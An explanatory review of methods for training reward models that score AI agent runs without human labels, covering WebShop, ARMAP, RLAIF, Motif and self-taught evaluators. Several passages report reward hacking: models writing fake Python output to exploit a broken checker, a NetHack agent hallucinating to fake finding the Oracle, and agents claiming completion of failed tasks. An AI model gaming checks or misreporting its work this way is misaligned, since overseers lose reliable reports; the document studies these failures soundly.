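# Training reward models for AI agents on synthetic data, without human labels or very large models

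## What an agent reward model is and where its labels come from

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions. It receives an instruction, looks at a web page, phone screen or command line, chooses an action, looks at the result, and repeats this until the run ends. An agent reward model is a second model that reads the record of a run and scores how well it served the instruction. Developers use the scores to choose between several attempts at a task and to train better agents. To learn to score, the reward model needs example runs with labels, which are judgments of how well each run did. Getting these labels is most of the difficulty of building a reward model. They usually come from people who read the runs or from the largest commercial language models. Both are expensive, and much of the research since early 2025 has been about doing without one or the other.

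### A shopping task from start to finish

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are suitable for rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent starts at a search page, types a query and gets a list of results. It opens a product, picks the colour, perhaps opens the description to see whether the shoe is waterproof, goes back, and clicks Buy, which ends the run. Each page the agent sees is an observation, and each search or click is an action. The trajectory is the instruction followed by all the observations and actions in order. The outcome is what the agent has bought at the end. Some definitions of a trajectory, such as the one in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), also include the reasoning that the agent writes before each action.

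WebShop can grade the purchase automatically because every product has a hidden list of attributes. A program divides the number of conditions the purchase meets by the total number of conditions, then multiplies the result by a factor that is low when the product is entirely the wrong type. The sneakers have four conditions (waterproof, soft sole, colour, price), so waterproof black-and-blue sneakers at 75 dollars with hard soles would get 3/4. Yao and colleagues count only a full score of 1 as a success, so this run would be a failure with partial credit.

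Real online shops and most other software have no hidden list matched to the user's request. A learned reward model is meant to score an agent's work without one.

### Scores for whole runs and for single steps

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt to train such a scorer without human labels, defines the reward model as a function r = R(x, h), where x is the instruction and h is the rest of the trajectory, consisting of N actions and N + 1 observations. R can be an existing language model, often one that also takes images, with an added final layer that outputs a single number instead of words. Other reward models write out a verdict of success or failure, sometimes with reasons. The word "judge" covers any model that gives a verdict on a trajectory, whether it was trained to do so or only prompted.

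An outcome label applies to the whole trajectory, such as 0.75 for the hard-soled sneakers or simply "failure", and doesn't show where the run went wrong. A step label applies to a single action or intermediate state. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common definition of a step score for reasoning problems: the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer. If we apply this definition to the shopping task, opening the page of a hard-soled shoe lowers the score only a little, since the agent can still go back, but clicking Buy on it lowers the score to zero.

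People find it hard to label individual steps. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for the earliest decisive error in failed runs that averaged 156 steps. When two students marked the same run, they picked the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Annotators for *AgentRewardBench* agreed 89.3% of the time on the simpler question of whether a web agent had succeeded. The comparison is rough because the runs differ and because tracing a failure to its one origin is harder than marking a given step as good or bad. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports better agreement on related labels for coding agents, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) between 0.78 and 0.94. But both annotators started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably raised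 their agreement.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, in which the agent attempts the task n times, the reward model scores each trajectory, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. A judge that accepts or rejects runs instead of scoring them can also be used. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) takes the accepted run with the highest confidence, and picks at random if the judge accepts none. More attempts do not always help, since a larger pool is also more likely to contain an incorrect run that scores well. On 113 Android phone tasks in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026), picking from four recorded attempts gave a success rate of 64.60%, and picking from eight gave 65.49%. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) tested a 72-billion-parameter mathematics reward model on data analysis, and its result fell from 31.33%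 to 29.11% as n went from 8 to 16.

Tree search uses the scores during the task. Each state of the shop is a node and each action is a branch. The search program tries several branches, scores the runs they lead to, and further explores branches with high scores or few visits. An agent that has opened the page for the wrong shoe can return to the search results and open another. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, and it makes the result depend more on the scorer's accuracy. Beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial runs at each step, was unstable with several of the reward models in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*. The paper attributes this to greedy search exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

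Developers also use the scores to filter training data. They run an agent on many tasks, keep the trajectories that score well, and fine-tune a model on those. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. Even a modest training run needs many scores. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, count 51,200 for a run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task.

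### Learning from pairs

Many reward models learn from pairs: for one instruction x, a trajectory h⁺ that fulfils it and a trajectory h⁻ that does not. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻) )

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can read σ of the difference as the model's probability that h⁺ is the better run.

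Suppose the model scores a run that bought the right sneakers 3.0 and the run that bought the hard-soled pair 1.0. The difference is 2, σ(2) is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. For another instruction, it scores the good run 0.2 and the bad run 0.7. The difference is −0.5, σ(−0.5) is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises the good run's score relative to the bad run's in proportion to 1 − σ, which is 0.12 for the sneaker runs and 0.62 for the runs scored in the wrong order, so the wrongly ordered runs have about five times as much effect.

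The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the sneakers example, scores of 103 and 101 would give the same loss as 3 and 1, and the formula doesn't set a score above which a run counts as done.

Yes/no classification does set one. It treats each trajectory separately and uses σ(R) as the probability of success, so the loss is −log σ(R) for a success and −log(1 − σ(R)) for a failure. The hard-soled sneakers run, with a reward of 1.0, now has a loss of 1.31 because the model gives this failed run a 73% chance of having succeeded. Ranking the two runs correctly does not reduce that loss.

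Which loss works better should depend on how the reward model is used, because best-of-n needs only a ranking, while a filter needs a cut-off. Chen and colleagues compared the two losses in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, and the pairwise loss did better in all 16 comparisons. With best-of-n and a 70-billion-parameter agent, the score on unseen tasks was 57.0 with the pairwise loss and 43.3 with the other. With Reflexion, in which the agent retries until its score passes a threshold, the gains were mostly smaller, between 1.0 and 3.9 points. This fits the idea that pairwise training mainly improves the ranking.

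### Why labels are scarce

Either loss needs labelled trajectories, typically thousands of them. Language models learned to write from text already on the internet, but Chen and colleagues point out that records of multi-step interaction do not naturally occur there. Somebody has to run an agent in a working environment to get a trajectory, and then somebody has to read and label it.

Reading the runs is slow because they are long and the decisive mistake can be small. The median desktop recording in *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) has 121 steps. In one recording of 115 steps, the task is to make a logo that contains a triangle. A pentagon is inserted instead partway through, but the logo is then recoloured and exported as requested, so a hurried reader could easily mark the run as a success.

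Checking 850 pairs of instruction and recording for that benchmark took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators took about 20 minutes to check the errors a judge had flagged in a run from the benchmark τ-bench, and 30 for one from the coding benchmark DA-Code. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that, at 20 dollars an hour, labelling a trajectory costs 9.20 dollars for one existing benchmark and 38 dollars for another. Sun and colleagues were more careful than most, with three independent annotators per run and a senior review of disputed cases. They spent roughly 800 hours on 1,019 trajectories, or 47 minutes each. At that rate, 100,000 trajectories, about the size of the training set they later built, would take some 78,500 hours, close to forty years of full-time work for one person.

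The label for the sneaker purchase can come from several sources. A person or a large model can read the run and judge it. A program can compare the purchase with a list of requirements, as WebShop's does. A developer can restart the agent from the product page twenty times and count how many attempts succeed, which gives a step label. The developer can also build an example whose label is known in advance, for instance by pairing a successful purchase of red boots with the request for sneakers. The label can also be based on whether the customer returns the shoes.

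### Where a very large model can enter

A method that uses no human labels can still rely on a very large model in four ways. The large model can write the tasks, act in the environment to produce the trajectories, decide the labels, or serve as the reward model. A method may avoid a large model in one of these roles but use one in another, so any claim that the method doesn't need one has to be checked against all four.

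In the main experiments of Chen and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model did the scoring, but Llama 3 70B, which is more than twenty times larger, wrote the tasks, attempted them, and supplied the labels. The experiments therefore relied on a large model, but the paper's claim to need no state-of-the-art commercial model still holds, because anyone can download Llama 3 70B and it is not one of the commercial models the paper set out to avoid.

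"No human labels" and "no very large model" are also separate claims. Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model without new human annotation. They took its labels from trajectories on which several strong judges agreed, so they still depended on frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time. In WebShop, a program decides the outcome label without a model, but it takes its requirements from 12,087 instructions that crowd workers wrote. For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and people decided the final versions.

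### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Any label source makes mistakes, and it matters whether it accepts failed runs or rejects successful ones. Sun and colleagues measure success recall, the share of truly successful runs that a judge accepts, and fail recall, the share of truly failed runs that it rejects. The counts below are an invented example for a judge that has seen 1,000 runs.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
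|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Run truly failed | 140 | 560 | 700 |

Success recall is 270/300, or 90%, and fail recall is 560/700, or 80%. The 140 failed runs that the judge accepted are false successes. Even with recall this high, they make up about a third of the 410 accepted runs. If a weaker agent succeeded on only 100 of 1,000 tasks, the same judge would accept 90 good runs and 180 bad ones.

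A failed attempt scored as a success spoils only one task if the score is just used to choose among attempts, but it also affects later tasks if the score is used for training. In *AgentRewardBench*, one agent was told to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It found the cereal, put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge marked the purchase as made. A filter that relied on this judgment would keep the run, and a model fine-tuned on it would be trained to stop at the cart. Wrongly rejecting a good run mostly just means having to run another attempt.

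Reinforcement learning adds a further danger, because the agent can find an error and repeat it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on decimal arithmetic with a checker deliberately broken in different ways. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and learning was only delayed. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models began writing Python-like code with invented output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that accuracy in that run ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

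Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning down. Such errors multiply the training signal by success recall plus fail recall minus 1, which is 0.7 for the judge in the table. Errors that a model can learn to trigger stall or wreck training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) explains why this happens with software tests that pass a wrong program. The error recurs on every attempt, so it never averages out and keeps rewarding that program.

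The evidence is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out tests practically unchanged. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) states that its results do not establish that false positives are intrinsically more harmful than false negatives. These training experiments also used short answers in mathematics and code, so the size of the effect on long agent runs is uncertain. The most important factor seems to be whether the agent can trigger the error often enough to benefit from it. This is a real concern for judges of agent runs, because many rely on the agent's own account of what it did, and any language model can end a failed run by writing that the task is complete.

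## Before 2025: from human comparisons to labels written by models

### People as the label source

The pairwise loss is older than language-model agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players without access to the true reward. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, and its output served as the reward while the agent kept training and producing new clips. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons per task worked nearly as well as the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. One simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

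The labels were cheap because the clips were short. Contractors took three to five seconds per label, so 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage. A two-second clip can show whether a robot is upright, but not whether a web agent ordered the right shoes. Sun and colleagues spent 47 minutes per run on agent trajectories. At that rate, 5,500 labels would take about 4,300 hours. Christiano and colleagues had a version of this problem in the game Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. They suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

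They also found that labels collected early in training become less useful as the agent's behaviour changes. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, and repeated the same volley endlessly. A reward model therefore needs fresh labels throughout training, which adds to the cost when labels are already expensive. Later work mostly kept the same loss function but used models instead of people to write the labels.

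Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had human annotators mark each step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The training set contained 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A reward model built on GPT-4 was trained to predict these labels. It scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step could make the whole score low. Best-of-n selection with this model solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers.

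Even this team could not afford human labels for all its experiments, so to compare the two kinds of training fairly, it had the large reward model label solutions for training much smaller reward models. Later papers used no human annotators. Math-Shepherd (2024) estimated each step's label from repeated attempts to finish the solution from that step. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) builds chains of reasoning from symbolic rules and inserts errors, so the label of every step is known. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a line in the proof language Lean and labels the step correct if the proof checker accepts the line.

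These replacements also make mistakes. In one LeanPRM example, a step uses a true fact about divisibility, but the Lean line names the library theorem in a form the checker doesn't accept, so the correct step is labeled an error. Where no formal checker exists, a model often judges the steps instead. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses QwQ-32B, an open model, to label the steps of models that use search. In a human audit of 50 trajectories, agreement with its step labels was 84%. In a second audit, a frontier model agreed closely on final answers (a kappa of 0.82), moderately on searches (0.52) and hardly at all on intermediate reasoning (0.12).

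### A model's opinion in place of a person's

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harm with labels from a language model. The assistant produced two answers to each of many harmful prompts, and a language model picked the better answer according to one of about ten written principles for a harmless assistant. A reward model learned from these choices and from labels for helpfulness, which still came from people. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained with this reward model to earlier ones whose training had used human labels for harm.

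The general method became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared it directly with human feedback. For summarization, they trained one reward model on preferences from Google's PaLM 2 Large and another on human preferences. Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained with AI feedback to those from a baseline 71% of the time, and summaries from the model trained with human feedback 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When raters compared the two directly, they preferred each half the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

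The labeller did not have to be very large. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the model in training, supplied the preferences, the win rate over the baseline was still 68%. It rose to 74% when Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the small labeller score each new summary directly from 1 to 10. They point out that this avoids the staleness problem, though it means running the labeller on every attempt. Small labellers were more biased by the order of the answers in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

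AI feedback has since spread well beyond preference pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the same labelling models became general-purpose judges and then graders that follow written rubrics. A 2026 statistical review with the same title treats the labeller's bias as the main open question and discusses work that uses a few good human labels to correct plentiful AI labels. It also covers rewards that a program can check, the other replacement for human preferences.

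### Motif and ONI: a reward model for game events

NetHack is a dungeon game in which the player explores, fights monsters and collects items over thousands of turns. It shows a short message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "The door opens.", on 10 to 20% of screens. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used these messages to build a language model's knowledge of the game into the reward for an agent that was not a language model.

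The researchers first recorded about ten million screens from an existing NetHack agent at different stages of its training. They then gave 500,000 pairs of messages from these screens to Llama 2 70B, Meta's openly available chat model. For each pair, the model wrote some background on NetHack, analysed both messages, and chose the one that suggested better play, or neither. The researchers used these choices and the pairwise loss to train a small convolutional network, which reads a message character by character and outputs a single score. For a "neither" label, the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

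This transfer from a large model to a small one is called distillation. The large model judges a sample of events once, and the small one can then score every event the agent meets, which matters when training takes billions of steps. During play, the reward for a message m was

r(m) / N(m)^β if r(m) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

where r(m) is the network's score, N(m) counts how often the message has appeared in the current game, and β and ε are constants. If β were 1, a message with a score of 2 would earn 2 the first time and 0.5 the fourth time. The division discourages the agent from repeating one rewarding event, and the cut-off ε removes low scores, where the labels are noisy.

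An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the game score itself. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this partly to the learned reward coming earlier. For example, it rewards the agent for opening a door before the agent has found anything behind it. On a task that rewards the agent only for finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, an agent trained on both the learned reward and the task's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

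In most of those successes, though, the agent did not find the real Oracle. It rarely left the first level. Instead, it waited for a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations, and then stayed near another monster until that monster looked like the Oracle. The game's check counted this as success. An agent trained with only the task reward never found this trick, because it lacked the survival skills that the learned reward had taught. Slightly rewording the prompt for Llama 2 led to an agent that went down the dungeon as intended, so small changes to the labeling prompt can have large effects on the trained agent's behavior.

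*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to record screens in advance. Motif's screens came from an agent that had trained on the game score for a billion steps, so Motif needed a usable reward before it could learn a new one. The 2024 system, ONI, sends messages from the agent's current play to a language model on a separate machine and updates the reward model as labels come back, while the agent keeps playing. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled about 810,000 messages over two billion steps, or roughly one observation in 2,500.

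Zheng and colleagues tried three reward designs. The first stored each message in a table, labelled helpful or unhelpful, the second trained a classifier on those labels, and the third ranked pairs as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, and ranking did not significantly improve on the classifier. When they kept only 1% of the labels, performance dropped sharply with the table but barely changed with the classifier. This is fairly direct evidence that a small reward model can extend a large model's labels to events the large model never labelled.

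In Motif, success on a staircase task rose with the size of the labeller, from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. But ONI reran Motif with Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between the 8 and 70 billion parameter models on the score and Oracle tasks. Perhaps newer small models are already good enough to judge one-line messages, but the difference in tasks could also explain the result. Both systems' reward models score single events, not whether an agent has carried out an instruction. The goal is fixed in the labeller's prompt, so a new goal needs new labels.

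### The first general judges of web and phone agents

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a model to judge whole tasks. In most experiments, the model received the instruction, the list of actions and only the last screenshot, because earlier screenshots had not improved its verdicts. One version prompted GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model, directly. Another used a smaller open model to describe the screen in text, then gave the description to either the open model Mixtral or GPT-4.

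| Judge | Accuracy on WebArena (websites) | Accuracy on Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Screen description + GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Screen description + Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |

The WebArena figures are less impressive than they look, because the agent under test succeeded on only about 15% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have been right about 85% of the time. The improvement in agents that used the verdicts is better evidence. When a GPT-4 agent retried the tasks that GPT-4V judged as failed, its success rate rose by a relative 29%. Fine-tuning a phone agent on the steps that the Mixtral judge approved raised its successes from 8 to 14 out of 52 iPhone tasks, while fine-tuning on all steps raised them to 11.

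In the retry experiments, wrongly rejecting a run seemed to do more harm than wrongly accepting one, because an agent that repeated a task it had already completed nearly always failed the second time. This is an exception to the rule that a false rejection does little harm. Pan and colleagues also found that about 36% of the human demonstrations they checked in a large Android dataset had failed, often because the person stopped early or did the wrong task. Human demonstrations therefore need to be checked before they are used as examples of success.

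The open version was cheap to run, but it still depended on people and a frontier model for its training data. GPT-4V wrote the screen descriptions used to train the smaller model, and people corrected or removed the bad ones, leaving 1,263. Later benchmarks such as AgentRewardBench, which has human labels, let researchers study how often such judges mark failed attempts as successes, separately from their overall accuracy.

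### Reward models that make their own training pairs

A model can learn to judge text answers without anyone rating them if it trains on pairs built so that one answer is worse. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) built such pairs by altering the question. Suppose the question is how to wash a wool jumper. A model answers it normally, then writes a closely related question, such as how to wash a cotton shirt, and answers that as well as it can. The second answer is fluent and correct for the cotton shirt but a poor answer to the original question, so the first is treated as the better of the two.

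The judge, Llama 3 70B, then compared the two answers up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If any verdict matched the built-in label, Wang and colleagues kept the reasoning behind one matching verdict for training. Otherwise, they discarded the pair. Discarding pairs this way probably removes some where the "worse" answer was actually fine, but it also removes correctly labelled pairs that were too hard for the current judge. They fine-tuned the judge on the remaining examples and repeated the process with the improved judge.

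After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. Voting over 32 verdicts from the third-round model gave 88.7%. The same procedure with human preference labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset reached 87.0%, and a conventional reward model trained on those labels scored 88.8%. Agreement with people on another benchmark, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%.

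Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a deliberately bad answer to the original question. This method scored 80.7% after one round, against 83.8% for the method that altered the question. Deliberately bad answers may be too easy to recognise by their style. These results do not show that small models can teach themselves, because the judge had 70 billion parameters, Mixtral wrote the answers, and the 20,582 starting questions came from real users.

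In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the human labels for 15% of a preference dataset. They then used the model to label the rest by estimating the probability that each answer was good. At first they kept only pairs where one answer scored above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Once such pairs stopped helping, they used pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.3, which could include two good answers or two bad ones. They retrained the model on the selected pairs and repeated the process until too few pairs qualified.

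Across four datasets and three models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.88 percentage points, close to the accuracy of training on all the human labels. Llama 3 8B, for example, went from 56.9% to 68.56% on the dialogue dataset HH-RLHF, compared with 70.45% when trained on the full set of labels. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the second sometimes made the model worse. Huang and colleagues' convergence argument assumes that confident predictions are right more often than not. Selecting by confidence cannot remove errors that the model makes confidently, and retraining on those errors may reinforce them.

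Some later self-labelling methods start from prompts alone, without correct answers or a separate reward model. They reward a model's answers using signals such as its own confidence. These rewards depend on which group of answers the model happens to sample, and *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) tries to reduce that dependence.

### Goal relabelling from robots to language agents

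Goal relabelling takes a failed attempt and looks for a goal that it does fit, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the question and found an answer that did not fit it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) traces the idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993, but its best-known form is Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017.

Suppose a robot has to push a block to point A but pushes it to point B. The attempt earns no reward, and if every attempt fails, the robot has nothing to learn from. As *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains, Hindsight Experience Replay replaces the stored goal with one the robot did reach, such as point B, and recomputes the reward, so the attempt counts as a success. The new goal can be the final state or another state from the run. According to *ACDER* (2020), the best of the four original strategies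 was to pick four or eight new goals for each step from states later in the same run.

The method works only for goals near what the agent can already do. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that if the real goals lie far from the starting point, random exploration becomes exponentially less likely to reach them, and the agent keeps learning only from its failures. The method also assumes a function that maps each state to the one goal it achieves. For a block, that goal is its position. A shopping run that ends with waterproof, hard-soled sneakers fits many instructions, including "buy waterproof sneakers" and "buy blue shoes for under 90 dollars", and no simple function can select one.

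For language agents, a language model fills this gap by reading the run and describing what the agent achieved. BAGEL (Murty et al., 2024) starts from random exploration of websites and other software. One model writes an instruction for each run, an agent attempts that instruction, and the first model describes the new attempt. These steps repeat until the run and the instruction match better. The results serve as worked examples in the agent's prompt. Labels that used to be true by definition are now correct only if the model's description is accurate.

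### What agents still lacked at the end of 2024

Relabelling gave language agents successful examples without human labels, but a reward model also needs failures, preferably ones that resemble the successes. Self-Taught Evaluators had produced such failures for text by generating one extra answer per question. A failed agent run is harder to make because every page the agent sees has to follow from its previous action. Researchers must either run the agent in a working environment or edit the record of an existing run while keeping it believable.

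Labeling individual steps was a separate problem. A line of algebra is right or wrong when it is written, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from the run's outcome. That requires many more runs.

It was also unclear how reliable a model's judgments of an agent's work were. Lee and colleagues could check AI preferences against human ones because people can compare two summaries quickly. For long agent runs, human labels were scarce and, as the failed Android demonstrations suggest, sometimes wrong. Preference labels were not tested against replayed outcomes until 2026.

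## February 2025: renaming the goal of a run and altering its actions

ARMAP, which Chen and colleagues released in February 2025, uses one agent run to make both the success and the failure in a training pair. A language model rewrites the instruction to fit what the agent did, so the run counts as a success. The model then alters some of the actions in a copy of the run, which should make the copy a failure. No person reads the runs. The pairs train a small reward model that helps agents choose between attempts.

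### How ARMAP makes a pair

In the main experiments, Llama 3 70B generated all the data. Given an observation of the environment, such as a page of the shop, and a few sample tasks, it proposed an instruction. An agent running on the same model then tried to carry the instruction out. Agents often end up doing something else, so the model read the finished run and wrote a refined instruction to match it. BAGEL had relabelled runs in a similar way, but it used them as examples in an agent's prompt, whereas ARMAP uses them to train a reward model. To make the failed half of the data, the model took the refined instruction and its run, and changed actions so that the new run would miss at least one requirement.

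In one WebShop pair, the instruction is to buy two long-lasting Bluetooth speaker units for a soundbar, with an impedance of 4 ohms, a power of 6 watts and a price below 50 dollars. In the successful run, the agent opens and buys a pair of speakers rated at 4 ohms and 6 watts, priced at 28.36 dollars. In the altered run, it opens and buys a different product from the same maker, priced at 42.66 dollars. These speakers also have an impedance of 4 ohms, but they come only in 10, 15 and 20 watts.

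This failure is useful because the two runs look alike. In both, the agent buys a product with the right impedance and an acceptable price. In the altered run, the agent even writes that the product matches the 6-watt requirement before clicking on it. To rank the runs correctly, the reward model has to rely on the product page and ignore the agent's claim.

The ScienceWorld example is less convincing. The task is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen. In the supposedly successful run, the agent goes to the greenhouse, focuses on the jug and stops without moving it. In the failed run, the agent goes to the greenhouse, connects a painting to the kitchen and tries to connect itself to a bathtub. The pair therefore consists of a half-finished run and a nonsensical one, but they are still ranked in the right order, and the pairwise loss requires only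 that.

It isn't entirely clear where the observations in the altered runs come from. Chen and colleagues describe performing the new actions in the environment, and the speaker example includes a screenshot of the second product. But for ScienceWorld, they prompt the model to write a whole failed run, and the sample run in the prompt includes room descriptions that would normally come from the simulator. If the model wrote some of the observations itself, they may not follow from the agent's actions.

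The reward model is built on VILA, an open 3-billion-parameter model that takes text and images as input. Chen and colleagues trained it on 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for the Game of 24, a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. Writing the instructions and exploring the environments took 6.6 million tokens (word fragments) for WebShop, 2.5 million for ScienceWorld and 12.8 million for the Game of 24, or about 22 million in all. Chen and colleagues don't mention the altered runs in this count, so the true total may be higher. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, the data would cost about 22 dollars. A person spending five minutes on each run would need about 400 hours to read the 4,872 WebShop runs alone.

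### Is judging easier than doing?

Chen and colleagues chose to train a judge instead of a better agent because, they argue, "in most agent applications, evaluation is easier than generation". A shopping agent has to think of search terms, read the results and pick the right options, while a judge only has to compare the purchase with the request. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives similar examples from other fields. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works.

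One of the two works cited for the premise, Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, supports a much narrower claim. It compares learning to produce samples from a probability distribution with learning to calculate how probable a given sample is. Kearns and colleagues had found a case in which only the first is feasible, and Naor found a class of distributions for which only the second is. Neither is therefore easier in general, and Naor's result is not about agents.

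A sudoku is easy to check because the whole answer is visible and the rules are exact, but the record of an agent's run may not contain what the judge needs. If an agent buys sneakers without opening the product description, the record may not show whether they are waterproof, and the judge would have to open the page to find out. To confirm that an agent bought the cheapest cereal, a judge has to know what the others cost, so in both cases judging includes part of the original task.

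ARMAP's most common mistake was to overlook one of several conditions. In one example, the reward model accounted for price and size but missed a requirement about fluoride that could only be checked in the product description. Relabelling might contribute to this, since a model that writes an instruction from a run can only include details that the run contains. The reward model also gave more weight to the colour of a blackout shade than to its size, and it lacked the biological knowledge to compare the lifespans of dragonflies and chipmunks.

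Evidence from other agents also counts against the premise, at least for judges without special training. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) tested such judges on about 1,300 runs on websites and desktop computers. Gemini 2.0 accepted 96% of the successful runs but caught only 42% of the failures, for an overall accuracy of 61%. Gemini 2.5 Lite caught 34% of the failures. The judges often explained away the agent's mistakes in their reasoning. With a two-step prompting method, Gemini 2.0 caught 55% of the failures, but the share of successful runs it accepted fell by two percentage points.

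Chen and colleagues tested the premise by training VILA as an agent on the successful halves of their ScienceWorld pairs. It scored 18.6 out of 100 on "seen", one of the benchmark's two test sets. Phi, a 3.8-billion-parameter agent guided by VILA as a reward model, scored 20.0 with best-of-n and 28.3 with tree search. They concluded that learning to judge is easier than learning to act. However, Phi could make up to ten attempts per task while the trained agent apparently made one, so a fairer test would have given both ten. With best-of-n, the simpler comparison, the difference was only 1.4 points.

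The other comparison is more informative because it kept the agent and the search methods the same and replaced the trained 3B reward model with Llama 70B, prompted with two scored example runs. Phi scored 20.0 with best-of-n and 28.3 with tree search when using the trained model, compared with 16.0 and 26.5 when using the prompted Llama. The small model thus did at least as well as a model of the same family and size as the one that had made its training data. This is probably because Llama made the pairs by looking at a finished run and writing an instruction for it, which is easier than judging whether an unfamiliar run fulfils a given instruction. The 1.8-point difference with tree search is small, though, and comes from one agent on one test set.

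### Results with four agents

Chen and colleagues tried the reward model with four open agents and three ways of using its scores. Agents could make up to 10 attempts per task, or 100 in the Game of 24. The two columns without a reward model show the result of a single attempt, either sampled (the agent picks tokens with some randomness) or greedy (it always picks the most probable next token). WebShop and ScienceWorld award partial credit, and the Game of 24 figures are the percentage of 100 puzzles solved.

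| Agent and task | Sampled | Greedy | Reflexion | Best-of-n | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, WebShop | 52.0 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Llama 70B, ScienceWorld seen | 53.9 | 57.2 | 59.0 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| Llama 70B, ScienceWorld unseen | 50.6 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| Llama 70B, Game of 24 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 19.0 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, WebShop | 56.4 | 57.7 | 58.3 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
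| Llama 8B, ScienceWorld seen | 24.5 | 29.9 | 31.2 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
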